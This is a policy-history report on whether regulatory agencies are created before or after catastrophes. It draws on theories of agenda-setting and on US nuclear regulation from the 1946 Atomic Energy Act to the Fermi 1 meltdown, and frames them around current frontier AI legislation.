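# Do new regulatory agencies arise before or after catastrophe?

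## What counts as a new agency, a catastrophe, and "before"?

A regulatory agency is a public body with legal power to set rules for private conduct, license it, inspect it or punish breaches. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft. A common view is that governments create such bodies only after a disaster, such as a plant leak or a medicine that poisons its users. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the US drug law of 1938, discusses this view as the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event causes a public outcry that pushes elected officials to regulate a danger they had ignored for years. The idea goes back at least to the work of Marver Bernstein and Anthony Downs. Its main rival is capture theory, which holds that regulation ends up serving the industries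 it regulates.

The tragedy narrative has become a standard argument about artificial intelligence. In July 2017 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told a meeting of US state governors that regulation normally comes about when "a whole bunch of bad things happen, there's a public outcry", and many years later an agency follows, over the objections of the companies concerned (The Independent, *Elon Musk*). Musk wanted AI to be an exception, arguing that it puts civilisation itself at risk, which car accidents, plane crashes and faulty drugs never did (Fortune, 2017).

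Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the head of an AI company told him that governments will not step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. According to Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the executive considered such a disaster the best case, because the alternative was no intervention and then something larger, perhaps irreversible. Russell gave NDTV much the same account. This is a secondhand report of one unnamed executive's guess, and running an AI company does not make someone an authority on legislative history. But if the guess is right, governments will not create an agency to prevent AI catastrophes until one has happened.

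Politicians reject waiting for a catastrophe, at least in principle. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action," he wrote in the veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The bill would have created a new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, but Newsom objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, recounts that he signed a lighter law with no such board a year later. California therefore acted on catastrophic AI risk without having had an AI catastrophe, but did not create the agency. Whether that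 counts for or against the tragedy narrative depends on how we define an agency, a catastrophe and "before".

### How an American regulator comes into being

Congress creates most federal regulators by passing a statute that names the body and sets out its duties and powers. A president can also create one by moving offices and staff from several departments into a new body, either by executive order or by a reorganisation plan submitted to Congress. Richard Nixon assembled the Environmental Protection Agency this way in 1970. Reorganisation only transfers powers that Congress has already granted, so a president who wants new authority over private firms must get it from Congress.

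Congress can also give new powers to an existing office instead of creating a new one. In 1906 the Pure Food and Drugs Act gave the Bureau of Chemistry, part of the Department of Agriculture, limited powers over impure and misbranded goods. The bureau was the precursor of the FDA, as the Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* explains.

All this makes agencies hard to count. The list of federal bodies that have closed, moved or changed their names since March 1933 fills 57 pages of the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Government Manual* (2006). David Lewis and Jennifer Selin of Vanderbilt University, who compiled a sourcebook on the executive branch, concluded that "there is no authoritative list of government agencies", according to Government Executive's *How Big is Government?* (2013). Anyone calculating the percentage of agencies that followed a disaster must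 therefore first choose a list, and that choice may determine the result.

A better test is whether a body has regulatory powers. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched the federal government for agencies that might serve as models for an AI regulator. They scored the Office of Commercial Space Transportation separately, although it sits inside the Federal Aviation Administration, and they left the National Science Foundation out of their top group because it regulates nobody. By the same reasoning, a new office inside an old department counts as a new agency if it can regulate. This matters for AI because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would put regulation of frontier models under a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)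 Act* places it with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

An existing agency that gains a new power is harder to classify. Strictly, it isn't a new agency, but excluding such cases would leave out the 1938 drug law, one of the main examples used to support the tragedy narrative. So it makes more sense to include them and date them by when the agency gained the power.

### Three dates

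People who say that a regulator came after the disaster may mean any of three dates. The founding date is when the body came into existence. The power date is when it got binding power over safety, meaning legal authority to forbid an activity, license it or order changes to it. Giving advice, publishing guidance and testing products with the maker's consent do not count. The date of first use is when the body first used that power on someone.

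An agency can gain important powers decades after it is founded. The FDA's forerunner had limited powers from 1906, but the 1906 act did not let it keep new drugs off the market, which the Reason Foundation's review of a history by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter identifies as the agency's most important power. Early founding still helps, because an existing agency can ask for more powers. The agency's own history, FDA's *Part II*, describes how it found a receptive audience for its requests after Franklin Roosevelt's election. The requests included a clear right to inspect factories and control over advertising.

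Even a single regulatory power can have several dates. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue the first rules, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. The date of passage is the right one for questions about politics, since that is when legislators decided, but the date the power took force matters for whether a regulator could have stopped a particular accident.

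For catastrophic AI risk, the power date matters most, because a body that can only advise cannot stop a dangerous model, however early it was founded. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation is roughly in this position. CSIS describes it as testing unreleased models under agreements with the companies that build them.

### Catastrophe, slow harm and near miss

This report defines a catastrophe as an event or short run of events that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The figures come from current American legislation on frontier AI. According to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm of that size in a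 single incident. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act use the same figures. Illinois lawmakers also used them in the frontier bill they passed in 2026, Pluribus News reported.

The numbers are a recent convention. The Californian bill's threshold was still 100 people in July 2025, but had fallen to 50 by the time of a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), sets the threshold at 100 or more and would shield developers from liability if they publish safety protocols and follow them. CSIS notes that the European Union's definition is broader and includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. Nobody has shown that politics changes once casualties pass 50. A fixed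 number is useful mainly because it stops people from calling an accident a catastrophe when that suits their side.

Definitions written for AI don't fit historical cases perfectly. The FRONTIER Act doesn't count falls in share prices as property damage. Read literally, that would exclude much of the harm of a stock-market crash, so a history that includes financial regulators should count financial losses as damage. The bill also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Applied to 1945, that exclusion would leave out the atomic bombings and make the Atomic Energy Commission of 1946 look like a regulator founded before its technology had done much harm, rather than after a catastrophe.

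The phrase "single incident" is missing from an earlier draft by the same two representatives, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). *Policy Tragedy* separates instantaneous disasters, such as the Union Carbide gas leak at Bhopal in India, from slowly materialising ones, such as the thousands of birth defects that followed the use of the sedative thalidomide in Europe and Australia in the late 1950s. For sorting agencies, slow harm means damage that builds up over years without one decisive event. Road deaths and air pollution are clear examples. Thalidomide is a borderline case, but one product did the damage within a few years, so it seems fairer to call it a catastrophe.

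A near miss is an accident or failure that could have become a catastrophe but did not. Near misses are hard to identify because doing so requires judging what might have happened, and the AI bills treat them differently. Losing control of a frontier model is a "critical safety incident" under the FRONTIER Act even if nobody is harmed, but under the RAISE Act it qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury.

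Scandals belong with near misses and slow harm. In a scandal, a journalist or campaigner exposes damage that has gone on for some time, as Upton Sinclair did with the meat industry in *The Jungle*, and legislators respond to the exposure without any new accident.

### Four classes, and the question of cause

With a date and a definition of harm in hand, an agency falls into one of four classes.

| Timing class | What had happened by the chosen date |
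|---|---|
| Before any harm | No notable damage from the activity |
| After lesser harm | Near misses, slow harm or scandal, but no catastrophe |
| After a catastrophe at home | A catastrophe from the activity in the same country |
| After a catastrophe elsewhere | A catastrophe abroad, or in another field |

An anticipatory agency is one that a government creates before the activity in question has caused a catastrophe, even if it has already caused lesser harm. A reactive agency is created after such a catastrophe and largely because of it. The catastrophe may have happened in another country. If the same kind of plant exploded abroad and alarmed legislators into acting, the agency is reactive. An agency created after a disaster in an unrelated industry is anticipatory, though hardly a pure case of foresight. The classes can also overlap. A country with only near misses of its own may legislate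 after a neighbour's disaster, in which case the report should note both facts.

The hard part of the definition is "largely because of it", since the order of events alone cannot establish cause. *Policy Tragedy* cites Senate hearings on a new food and drug bill from December 1933, and further hearings in 1934 and 1935. The mass poisoning usually given as the cause of the 1938 drug law happened in 1937, so it cannot have put the subject before Congress, though it may have got the bill passed or changed its contents. In such cases it helps to know whether a bill was under discussion before the disaster, and which clauses changed afterwards.

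An invented example shows how much the answer depends on these choices. Suppose a mountain country whose cable cars have never hurt anyone founds a Cableway Office in 1950, made up of four engineers who publish advice. In 1962 a cabin falls, killing or seriously injuring 44 people. In 1964 parliament gives the office the power to license and close lines. Another cabin falls in 1967, killing 70 people, and in 1969 the office closes a line for the first time.

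The Cableway Office arose before any harm if judged by its founding date, after lesser harm if judged by its power date, and after a catastrophe at home if judged by its date of first use. The harm before the power date counts as lesser because 44 casualties fall short of the threshold. If the threshold were 40, the 1964 law would count as a response to a catastrophe, or at least as following one. A campaigner who believes that regulators only ever follow disasters can correctly cite 1962 and 1964, and an opponent can correctly cite 1950.

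Suppose also that the licensing bill had first reached parliament in 1960 and stalled there. The law still came after the 1962 accident, but it had been proposed two years before the accident. Without the accident, the bill might have passed a few years later or died in committee. To find out, someone would have to go through the committee's files and work out how the votes stood in 1961.

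## Why might a disaster be needed before a regulator is created?

In the invented example, the cable-car bill had been stuck for two years when the cabin fell. Theories of how regulators arise differ on what gets a bill like that passed. Some political scientists think an accident does it by drawing attention to an existing proposal, and others think it does it by making the public angry. One argument from economics is that the regulated firms themselves ask for the law, in which case no accident is necessary.

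### Stalled proposals and policy windows

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of how stuck proposals become law in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three mostly separate streams: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists work on, and politics, such as elections and the national mood. When the streams meet, a policy window opens, a short period in which a stuck proposal can pass. A disaster can open a window, and political scientists then call it a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible, harmful event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda.

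American law on oil spills fits this account well. The House and Senate had been deadlocked over a liability law since 1975, and some frustrated supporters predicted that only a catastrophic spill would end the stalemate (Kahn 2007, *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*). On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. From 1989 to 1991, the New York Times ran about 308 more articles a year mentioning oil spills than in other years, after adjusting for the amount of oil spilled. The House passed a liability bill 375 to 5, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in 1990.

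The spill gave newspapers a story and voters a reason to think about a subject most of them had ignored. Committee chairs called hearings, and people who had wanted a liability law for years came to testify and had a draft ready. Members who had held out over the details now had to vote while newspapers were printing photographs of oil-covered birds, and presumably few wanted to be seen blocking the bill.

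A proposal for a new agency has to exist before the disaster because attention fades quickly afterwards. Kahn found that New York Times coverage of individual environmental disasters fell to zero within three years. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant came up 52 times in hearings during the Congress then sitting, but only three times in the Congress of 1987–88. A bill for a new agency has to settle its powers, its budget and which departments lose staff to it. If nobody has started that work before the disaster, attention may fade before there is a bill to vote on.

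Kingdon's theory predicts a proposal before the disaster and a law soon after it. It doesn't require a disaster, because an election can also open a policy window, as when the FDA got a friendly reception after Roosevelt's victory in 1932. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Kingdon found that transport policy was more sensitive to crises than health policy, partly because of how concentrated the damage is. A plane crash kills people in one place on one day, unlike most diseases. According to the same notes, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences mostly reinforced existing concerns.

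### What happened after earthquakes, hurricanes, spills and reactor accidents

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, tried to measure these effects in *After Disaster*, which compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to Deegan's *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making* (2003), Birkland compared congressional testimony, hearings and legislation before and after disasters over about thirty years. He treated each disaster as only a potential focusing event. Whether it became an actual one depended on existing conditions, including the strength of the coalition for change.

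The kind of damage also mattered. Deegan, drawing on Birkland, compares an oil spill with a reactor leak. The leak may endanger more people, but photographs of a power station all look much the same, and the story soon drops off the front page. If that is right, the most dangerous accidents do not necessarily influence Congress the most.

Disasters seem to have changed policy least in the field of natural hazards, where they are most common. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* lists the main federal laws on the subject from 1950 to 2004. Some responded to particular events, but for decades the laws mostly paid for relief. Specialists instead wanted mitigation, meaning measures such as building codes and limits on floodplain construction that reduce future damage. Rebuilding is the best time to introduce such measures, yet Birkland found that they tend to get the least attention then, because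 officials and residents want life to return to normal. From 1988 to mid-1996, spending under the main federal mitigation programme was less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief.

Birkland's explanation is that nobody outside the professions campaigns on the issue. There is no popular movement against hurricanes comparable to the one against pollution, and politicians gain much more from handing out relief money quickly than from preventing damage that voters will never see. Earthquake policy did somewhat better, as a 1977 law set up a federal research programme, though this came years after the earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and California's San Fernando Valley in 1971. Earthquake policy had a community of scientists behind it, and Deegan notes that its hearings went to a science subcommittee, while hurricane hearings went to one on public works.

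The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was also created in this field, through a reorganisation plan in 1979. Birkland describes it as the culmination of efforts to organise the federal relief agencies, and does not link it to any single storm. FEMA is mainly a relief body with few regulatory powers, so it is weak evidence about how regulators begin. But it shows that an agency can be created for administrative reasons even in a field with many disasters.

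The Department of Homeland Security is a much clearer case of an agency that followed a focusing event. Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* reports that President George W. Bush's administration was reluctant to create it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and did so only under political pressure. The attacks explain when the department was created, but bargaining in Washington explains much of its design. Birkland argues that there was little reason to include FEMA, because emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had responded reasonably well. The FBI and the CIA, which had far more influence over whether an attack succeeded, stayed out, while FEMA was politically weaker and could not resist being included.

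### Public anger and the industry's own interests

The tragedy narrative gives the public a bigger role. Marver Bernstein, one of its early sources, wrote in the 1950s about regulatory commissions that are created amid conflict, start out vigorous and end up close to the firms they oversee. In 1972, Anthony Downs described how the public becomes alarmed about a problem, grows enthusiastic about solving it, learns what that would cost and loses interest. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* uses political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg's phrase "dramatic event or condition" for what sets off the public outcry.

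Kingdon's theory and the tragedy narrative both have the law following the disaster, but they differ on what came before. If the narrative is right, legislators ignored the danger until voters forced them to act, so we should find few serious bills from earlier years. Kingdon's theory predicts at least one, with supporters waiting for a chance to pass it. Committee records can help decide between the two, and *Policy Tragedy* examines the 1938 drug law in this way.

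Rothenberg's word "condition" makes the narrative harder to test because it covers dangers that have been present for decades. Other writers extend the idea to books and reports, such as the Nader report on car safety. Almost every regulated industry has had a bad condition, a scandal or a critical book at some point. If all of these count as tragedies, one will nearly always precede the agency, so the narrative predicts very little about timing.

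George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries generally seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Firms lobby governments to keep out new competitors, hold prices up, restrict substitute products and pay subsidies. Consumers lose, but each loses only a little, so few organise. Stigler tested the idea on occupational licensing and on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, where the railways had an interest in strict limits.

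If Stigler is right, the timing of a new regulator depends on the business cycle or a new competitor, and we should find regulators in industries that have never hurt anyone. But a disaster can matter even on an industry-centred account, because firms may also want regulation to restore trust. Kahn points out that one company's accident damages the whole industry's reputation, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power, and that firms in this position may be more willing to accept new rules. The regulator would then follow the disaster, just as in the tragedy narrative. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know what the industry was lobbying for before the accident and whether it changed its position.

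Stigler's theory explains why hairdressers need licences much better than it explains why Congress passed laws that industries plainly disliked. The bill for Superfund, the 1980 programme for cleaning up toxic waste, raised 86 percent of its money from taxes on the oil and chemical industries, which are unlikely to have asked for it.

### Fear that feeds on itself

The economist Timur Kuran and the lawyer Cass Sunstein also use Superfund as a leading example in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They start from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind, and add two social effects. People who know little about a danger adopt what others seem to believe, which is reasonable enough for each individual. People also repeat the common view, or keep quiet about their doubts, to avoid disapproval. Each new statement makes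 the danger easier to call to mind and so more believable to the next person. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade. A striking event usually starts it, and activists, companies or officials who stand to gain can help it along.

The Love Canal landfill in New York took in more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in the 1940s and 1950s. In the 1970s, residents complained of cancers, miscarriages and birth defects, and in August 1978 the state declared an emergency. National news covered the story heavily that autumn and returned to it in 1979 and 1980. By then, about 80 percent of Americans polled wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. Congress passed Superfund in 1980, and Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was pivotal.

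Kuran and Sunstein discuss Love Canal under the heading of costly errors, together with a scare over Alar, a chemical used on apples, and the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800. Not everyone saw Love Canal as a minor risk, and Kahn repeats a claim by the Environmental Protection Agency that 56 percent of the children born there between 1974 and 1978 had birth defects. Kuran and Sunstein say that cascades often do good by forcing a debate on long-neglected problems. Because cascades can also do serious harm, they propose insulating civil servants from sudden public demands and setting up an official source of scientific information about risks.

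A cascade depends on a memorable story, and the number of victims matters only to the extent that it helps create one. Slow harm can therefore lead to a large programme if people associate it with a particular place and a few angry residents. A big accident can also get almost no attention, as the 1986 chemical spill at Basel did in the American press, although it killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine. If this theory is correct, the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is useful for sorting cases but has little to do with why legislators act.

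### How Congress voted after five disasters

All these theories except Stigler's imply that legislators vote differently after a disaster. The economist Matthew Kahn tested this using five events that received heavy coverage: Love Canal, Three Mile Island, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez. His data were House of Representatives votes on 380 environmental measures between 1973 and 2002. The League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, had picked these as important and identified the environmental side of each. Fifteen of the votes came soon after one of the events and concerned the same subject.

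Kahn compared each member's votes on those fifteen measures with their votes on other environmental questions in the same year, controlling for general ideology. This removes the effect of some years having greener members than others. If disasters shock politicians into regulating, members should take the environmental side more often on the fifteen measures than on the others.

On post-disaster bills, members of Congress took the environmental side less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. They were also 2.1 points more likely not to vote, compared with a usual absence rate of 9.8 percent. Kahn's explanation is that disasters change the bills. Sponsors of the post-disaster bills had taken the environmental side in 72.7 percent of their votes over the whole period, against 56.9 percent for other sponsors. Greener members apparently saw an opening and asked for more than the average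 member would accept. When Kahn accounted for the sponsor's record in a somewhat smaller sample, the effect shrank from 3.3 points to 0.7 and was no longer statistically significant.

The average hides large differences between events. Members were 15.1 points more likely to take the environmental side on bills linked to Love Canal and 27 points less likely on those linked to Chernobyl. A member who took no corporate money was 5.7 points more likely to vote for a post-disaster measure than for other environmental measures, but each extra 10 points in the corporate share of a member's campaign funds cut the likelihood by 7.5 points. This suggests that industry keeps its influence after a disaster, as Stigler would expect, though here the firms were resisting regulation rather than seeking it.

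House votes on nuclear liability fit especially poorly with the idea that accidents change legislators' minds. In 1975 the House voted on removing the limit on what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident, and in 1987 it voted on raising the limit. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened between the two votes. Of the 129 members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting higher liability to opposing it, and only five switched the other way. The public, however, did react as the tragedy narrative would predict, at least at first. Opposition to building more nuclear plants rose from 30 percent in the month before Three Mile Island to 45 percent in the month after.

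I would not take Kahn's average to mean that disasters make regulation less likely. The League's list mostly leaves out measures that nearly everyone supported. In 1979, for example, the House voted 350 to 10 for more money to train nuclear inspectors, and the vote is not on the list. We would expect near-unanimous votes like this if a disaster had produced agreement. Some of the links between votes and disasters are also loose. A vote on cancelling an experimental reactor at Clinch River counts as a response to Three Mile Island, though the Carter administration had been trying to stop the reactor for three years.

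The study has further limits as evidence about new agencies. The programmes it describes mostly went to existing bodies. The Environmental Protection Agency received Superfund and a register of toxic emissions, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded its inspections. The data also cover only measures that reached a vote. If the main effect of a disaster is to get a stalled bill to the floor, as Kingdon thought, that effect would not appear in voting data alone. Congress also usually founds a regulator only once in each field, so nobody can compare the same member's votes on founding it before and after a disaster.

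A better test would need a list of dangerous activities, including those that never had a disaster and those that never got a regulator, and would record for each year whether each activity had yet had either. Kahn's five events were all famous, so they cannot show how often a disaster produces nothing. Even with such a list, accidents and agencies would tend to arrive together as an industry grew, even if neither caused the other, because an industry with ten times as many factories will probably have more accidents and will also give politicians more reason to regulate it.

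### Dangers that nobody has experienced

All this assumes that the disaster leaves behind a public and a legislature able to learn from it. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) considers the rarest and worst dangers. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. In a public lecture of the same name, Wiener pointed out that societies can overcome commons problems by learning from experience and acting together. A catastrophe that has never occurred provides no experience to learn from.

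He gives three reasons for neglect. The first, the "unavailability heuristic", is the converse of Kuran and Sunstein's argument: people who can recall no example of a danger treat it as unlikely. The second is mass numbing. Concern tends not to rise in proportion to the number of victims, so a million deaths do not feel a thousand times worse than a thousand. The third is underdeterrence. The threat of a lawsuit or a fine does little to prevent a harm so large that no company could pay for it or that no court might be left to hear the case.

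In OECD slides on risk policy, Wiener shows the public worrying more than experts about unusual events that come easily to mind, and remarks that a crisis often spurs new policy. He expects the reverse for dangers nobody has experienced, with experts worrying more than the public. Experts can publish warnings, but they are few, and their warnings alone are not the kind of outcry that the tragedy narrative relies on.

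The theory's prediction about timing is bleak for the largest hazards, because the first disaster may be the only one. With ordinary hazards, a society that regulates after the first disaster suffers once and benefits afterwards. Wiener therefore bases the case for acting early on this inability to learn, rather than on uncertainty, the usual argument for precaution. Many small risks are uncertain too, but we can learn from mistakes and correct them. He adds that early action also needs careful analysis, because a precaution against one catastrophe may raise the risk of another.

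How far the argument applies depends on what counts as experience. Legislators can learn from a smaller accident of the same kind, from a disaster abroad or from a weapon that uses the same technology. The executive quoted by Stuart Russell was counting on this kind of learning when he described a Chernobyl-sized AI disaster as the best case. Wiener describes a tendency, so one legislature that gave a regulator strong powers over a danger it knew only from experts would not refute him, but several would seriously weaken his view.

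## Was nuclear power regulated before anything went wrong?

Nuclear power is the usual example of a danger that legislators dealt with in advance. Congress founded the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, when no power station ran on a reactor, and let it license private reactors in 1954, before any company had built one. Wiener would not expect Congress to give a regulator strong powers over a danger it knew only from experts. Nuclear power is a weaker counterexample than these dates suggest, because the United States had dropped two atomic bombs the year before the first law, and the AEC spent most of its effort on weapons and on promoting nuclear power. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, partly because the public no longer trusted it on safety.

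Historians on the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work, wrote the fullest histories of these years. Mazuzan and Walker state in *Controlling the Atom* that the NRC did not restrict their access to documents or their conclusions. Their account is often critical of the AEC, but the NRC has less reason to object to such criticism than the AEC would have had.

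### The 1946 Act and the bomb

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed well over 100,000 people. The first fatal accidents followed at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists had designed the bombs. Physicists there surrounded a lump of plutonium by hand with material that reflected neutrons back into it, to find out how close it was to starting a chain reaction. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian misplaced a brick and set off a reaction, and he died 25 days later, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Harry Daghlian*. On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin had a similar accident with the same piece of plutonium and died nine days later. Los Alamos then halted this kind of experiment, the Nuclear Museum reports.

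APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) recounts that the physicist Robert Wilson had seen a dangerous experiment of this type and complained to the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer. Wilson had to leave the next day for the first bomb test and let the matter drop. He later believed he might have saved both men's lives if he had pursued it.

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, two months after Slotin's death, but there is little sign that the accidents influenced Congress. The War Department had started planning for the control of atomic energy in 1944, before the bomb existed. Its bill reached Congress in the autumn of 1945 and met opposition from atomic scientists, who wanted longer hearings. Mazuzan and Walker describe the fight that followed as mainly about whether soldiers or civilians would run the new agency. The civilians mostly won. The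 Act created a five-member commission appointed by the president, a military committee to advise it, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from both houses of Congress, to oversee it.

Under the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the government owned all fissionable material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, and nearly all the plants that could make it. Anyone who passed on atomic secrets in order to harm the country could face the death penalty. The Act also gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) some safety powers. The AEC could license civilian uses of atomic energy, inspect licensees and revoke their licences, and it had to take radioactive material back from any hospital or laboratory that ignored its safety standards. The AEC therefore met the definition of a regulatory agency from the start.

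The AEC had few private firms to regulate, however. Section 7 barred it from licensing any activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product, except in some kinds of research. A reactor fuelled with ordinary or lightly enriched uranium turns part of that uranium into plutonium, so in practice no company could have obtained a licence for a power station. In effect Congress had banned private nuclear power before anyone had tried it. The ban was a very strong form of binding power, but its purpose was to protect secrets and the supply of bombs, and it had little to do with public safety.

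### Private reactors and the dual mandate

Companies soon wanted to end the monopoly. In 1950 the chemical firm Monsanto offered to build reactors at its own expense that would generate electricity and make plutonium for the government to buy. In June 1953 the Joint Committee heard more than fifty people from 46 companies, organisations and government bodies. The companies told it they could make little progress without access to secret data.

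As Stigler's theory predicts, an industry was asking for a law, but these firms wanted to enter a field, while the firms in his theory mostly want to keep others out. Congress, however, acted mostly to keep the country's lead in nuclear technology and to show the world that the atom had peaceful uses, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). Officials feared that the Soviet Union would build civilian power stations first. In December 1953, President Eisenhower had promoted peaceful uses in a speech to the United Nations that also led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

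The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors under licence. It gave the AEC a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. The AEC also made and tested nuclear weapons. According to the preface to *Containing the Atom*, an NRC history of the 1960s, the AEC devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion.

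Licensing took two steps. A company first sent the AEC a safety analysis of its planned reactor, and if the AEC found this acceptable, it issued a construction permit. When the plant was finished, the AEC checked whether it fully met the safety requirements and, if so, issued a licence to load fuel and start operating. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, both reviewed each application, and the commissioners made the final decision.

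At the first step, the AEC required only "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at the chosen site without undue risk to the public, not a finished design. Nobody yet knew which type of reactor would work best or how some materials would behave under years of radiation, so the staff could not write general standards and judged each plant separately. With two steps, companies could start building while research on the open questions continued. But by the second step a company would have spent many millions of dollars on the plant, so refusing a licence would be much harder than refusing a permit.

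In practice, the AEC put promotion first. From January 1955 it offered companies free research in its laboratories, subsidies for their own research and seven years' free use of government fuel. It worried that strict rules would scare off investors. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that the benefits of atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The commissioners cared about safety, if only because an accident might destroy the industry. But they could see whether companies were building reactors, while nobody could yet tell whether unbuilt reactors would be safe enough. Walker and Wellock think this made it easier for officials to assume that safety problems would solve themselves than that reactors would get built.

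### A permit for a reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied for a permit to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It was to be a fast breeder, which makes at least as much new fuel as it burns. Unlike most reactors, it would not slow down the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, and it would be cooled by liquid sodium, a metal that can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

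The only comparable American reactor, a small experimental one at the AEC's site in Idaho, had partly melted on November 29, 1955. According to Mazuzan and Walker, scientists were deliberately running it with little coolant to study an instability, and they knew that it might melt. When it was time to shut the reactor down, the operator misunderstood the signal and used the slow motor-driven control rods. The chief scientist then hit the emergency control. All this took only about two seconds, but part of the core melted. The fuel rods had bent as they heated up, which sped up the reaction.

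The safety advisers met on June 3, 1956, and wrote to the AEC three days later that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor would be safe at that site. They had found nothing that showed it was unsafe. They doubted that the company could settle the open questions before the planned startup, and they asked the AEC to expand its own research on breeders. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the advisers' group on fast reactors, said he was about 95 percent confident that the proposed experiments would give the needed assurance, but some of his colleagues were only 50 percent confident. Some wanted a full prototype built in a remote place first. In a separate letter, Brooks warned that new technologies always bring surprises, many of them seemingly trivial details.

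The public learned of the letter almost by accident. At a budget hearing on June 28, Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told congressmen that he would attend the groundbreaking on August 8, to show that private industry was making progress. His agency had not yet decided whether to allow the reactor. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read out the advisers' conclusions to support a request for research money. The Joint Committee asked for the whole letter. The AEC would hand it over only if the committee kept it confidential, and the committee refused those terms. The governor of Michigan, where the reactor would stand, asked for a copy but did not get one.

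The AEC's staff agreed with the advisers about what the problems were but was more hopeful that they could be solved in time, especially after the company promised to run many of the tests the advisers had asked for. On August 2, 1956, the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against and the fifth commissioner, the mathematician John von Neumann, too ill to take part. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would not normally issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he argued that waiting might delay a very important programme and that the chances of solving the problems were very good. At his insistence the permit carried the word "conditional", which had no legal effect because the AEC's rules made every construction permit conditional.

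Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, accused the AEC of secret proceedings and said he would ask Congress to consider splitting it in two. Representative Chet Holifield of California promised a bill to do so. Their anger was partly political, since 1956 was an election year and the House had just defeated Holifield's bill to have the AEC itself build six reactors. The critics in Congress wanted nuclear power to be developed faster and publicly owned. Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961.

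The company finished the reactor, by then named Fermi 1, and on October 5, 1966, part of its fuel melted. According to HyperPhysics' *Fermi I Breeder Reactor*, workers took until the following August to find the cause, a loose piece of zirconium that had blocked the flow of sodium. The builders had added the zirconium lining as a precaution against a meltdown, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. Workers had noticed unusually high temperatures in June and August 1966 but had not found out why. Michigan News Source, citing the NRC, reports that the operators shut the reactor down, no unusual amount of radiation escaped and nobody was hurt.

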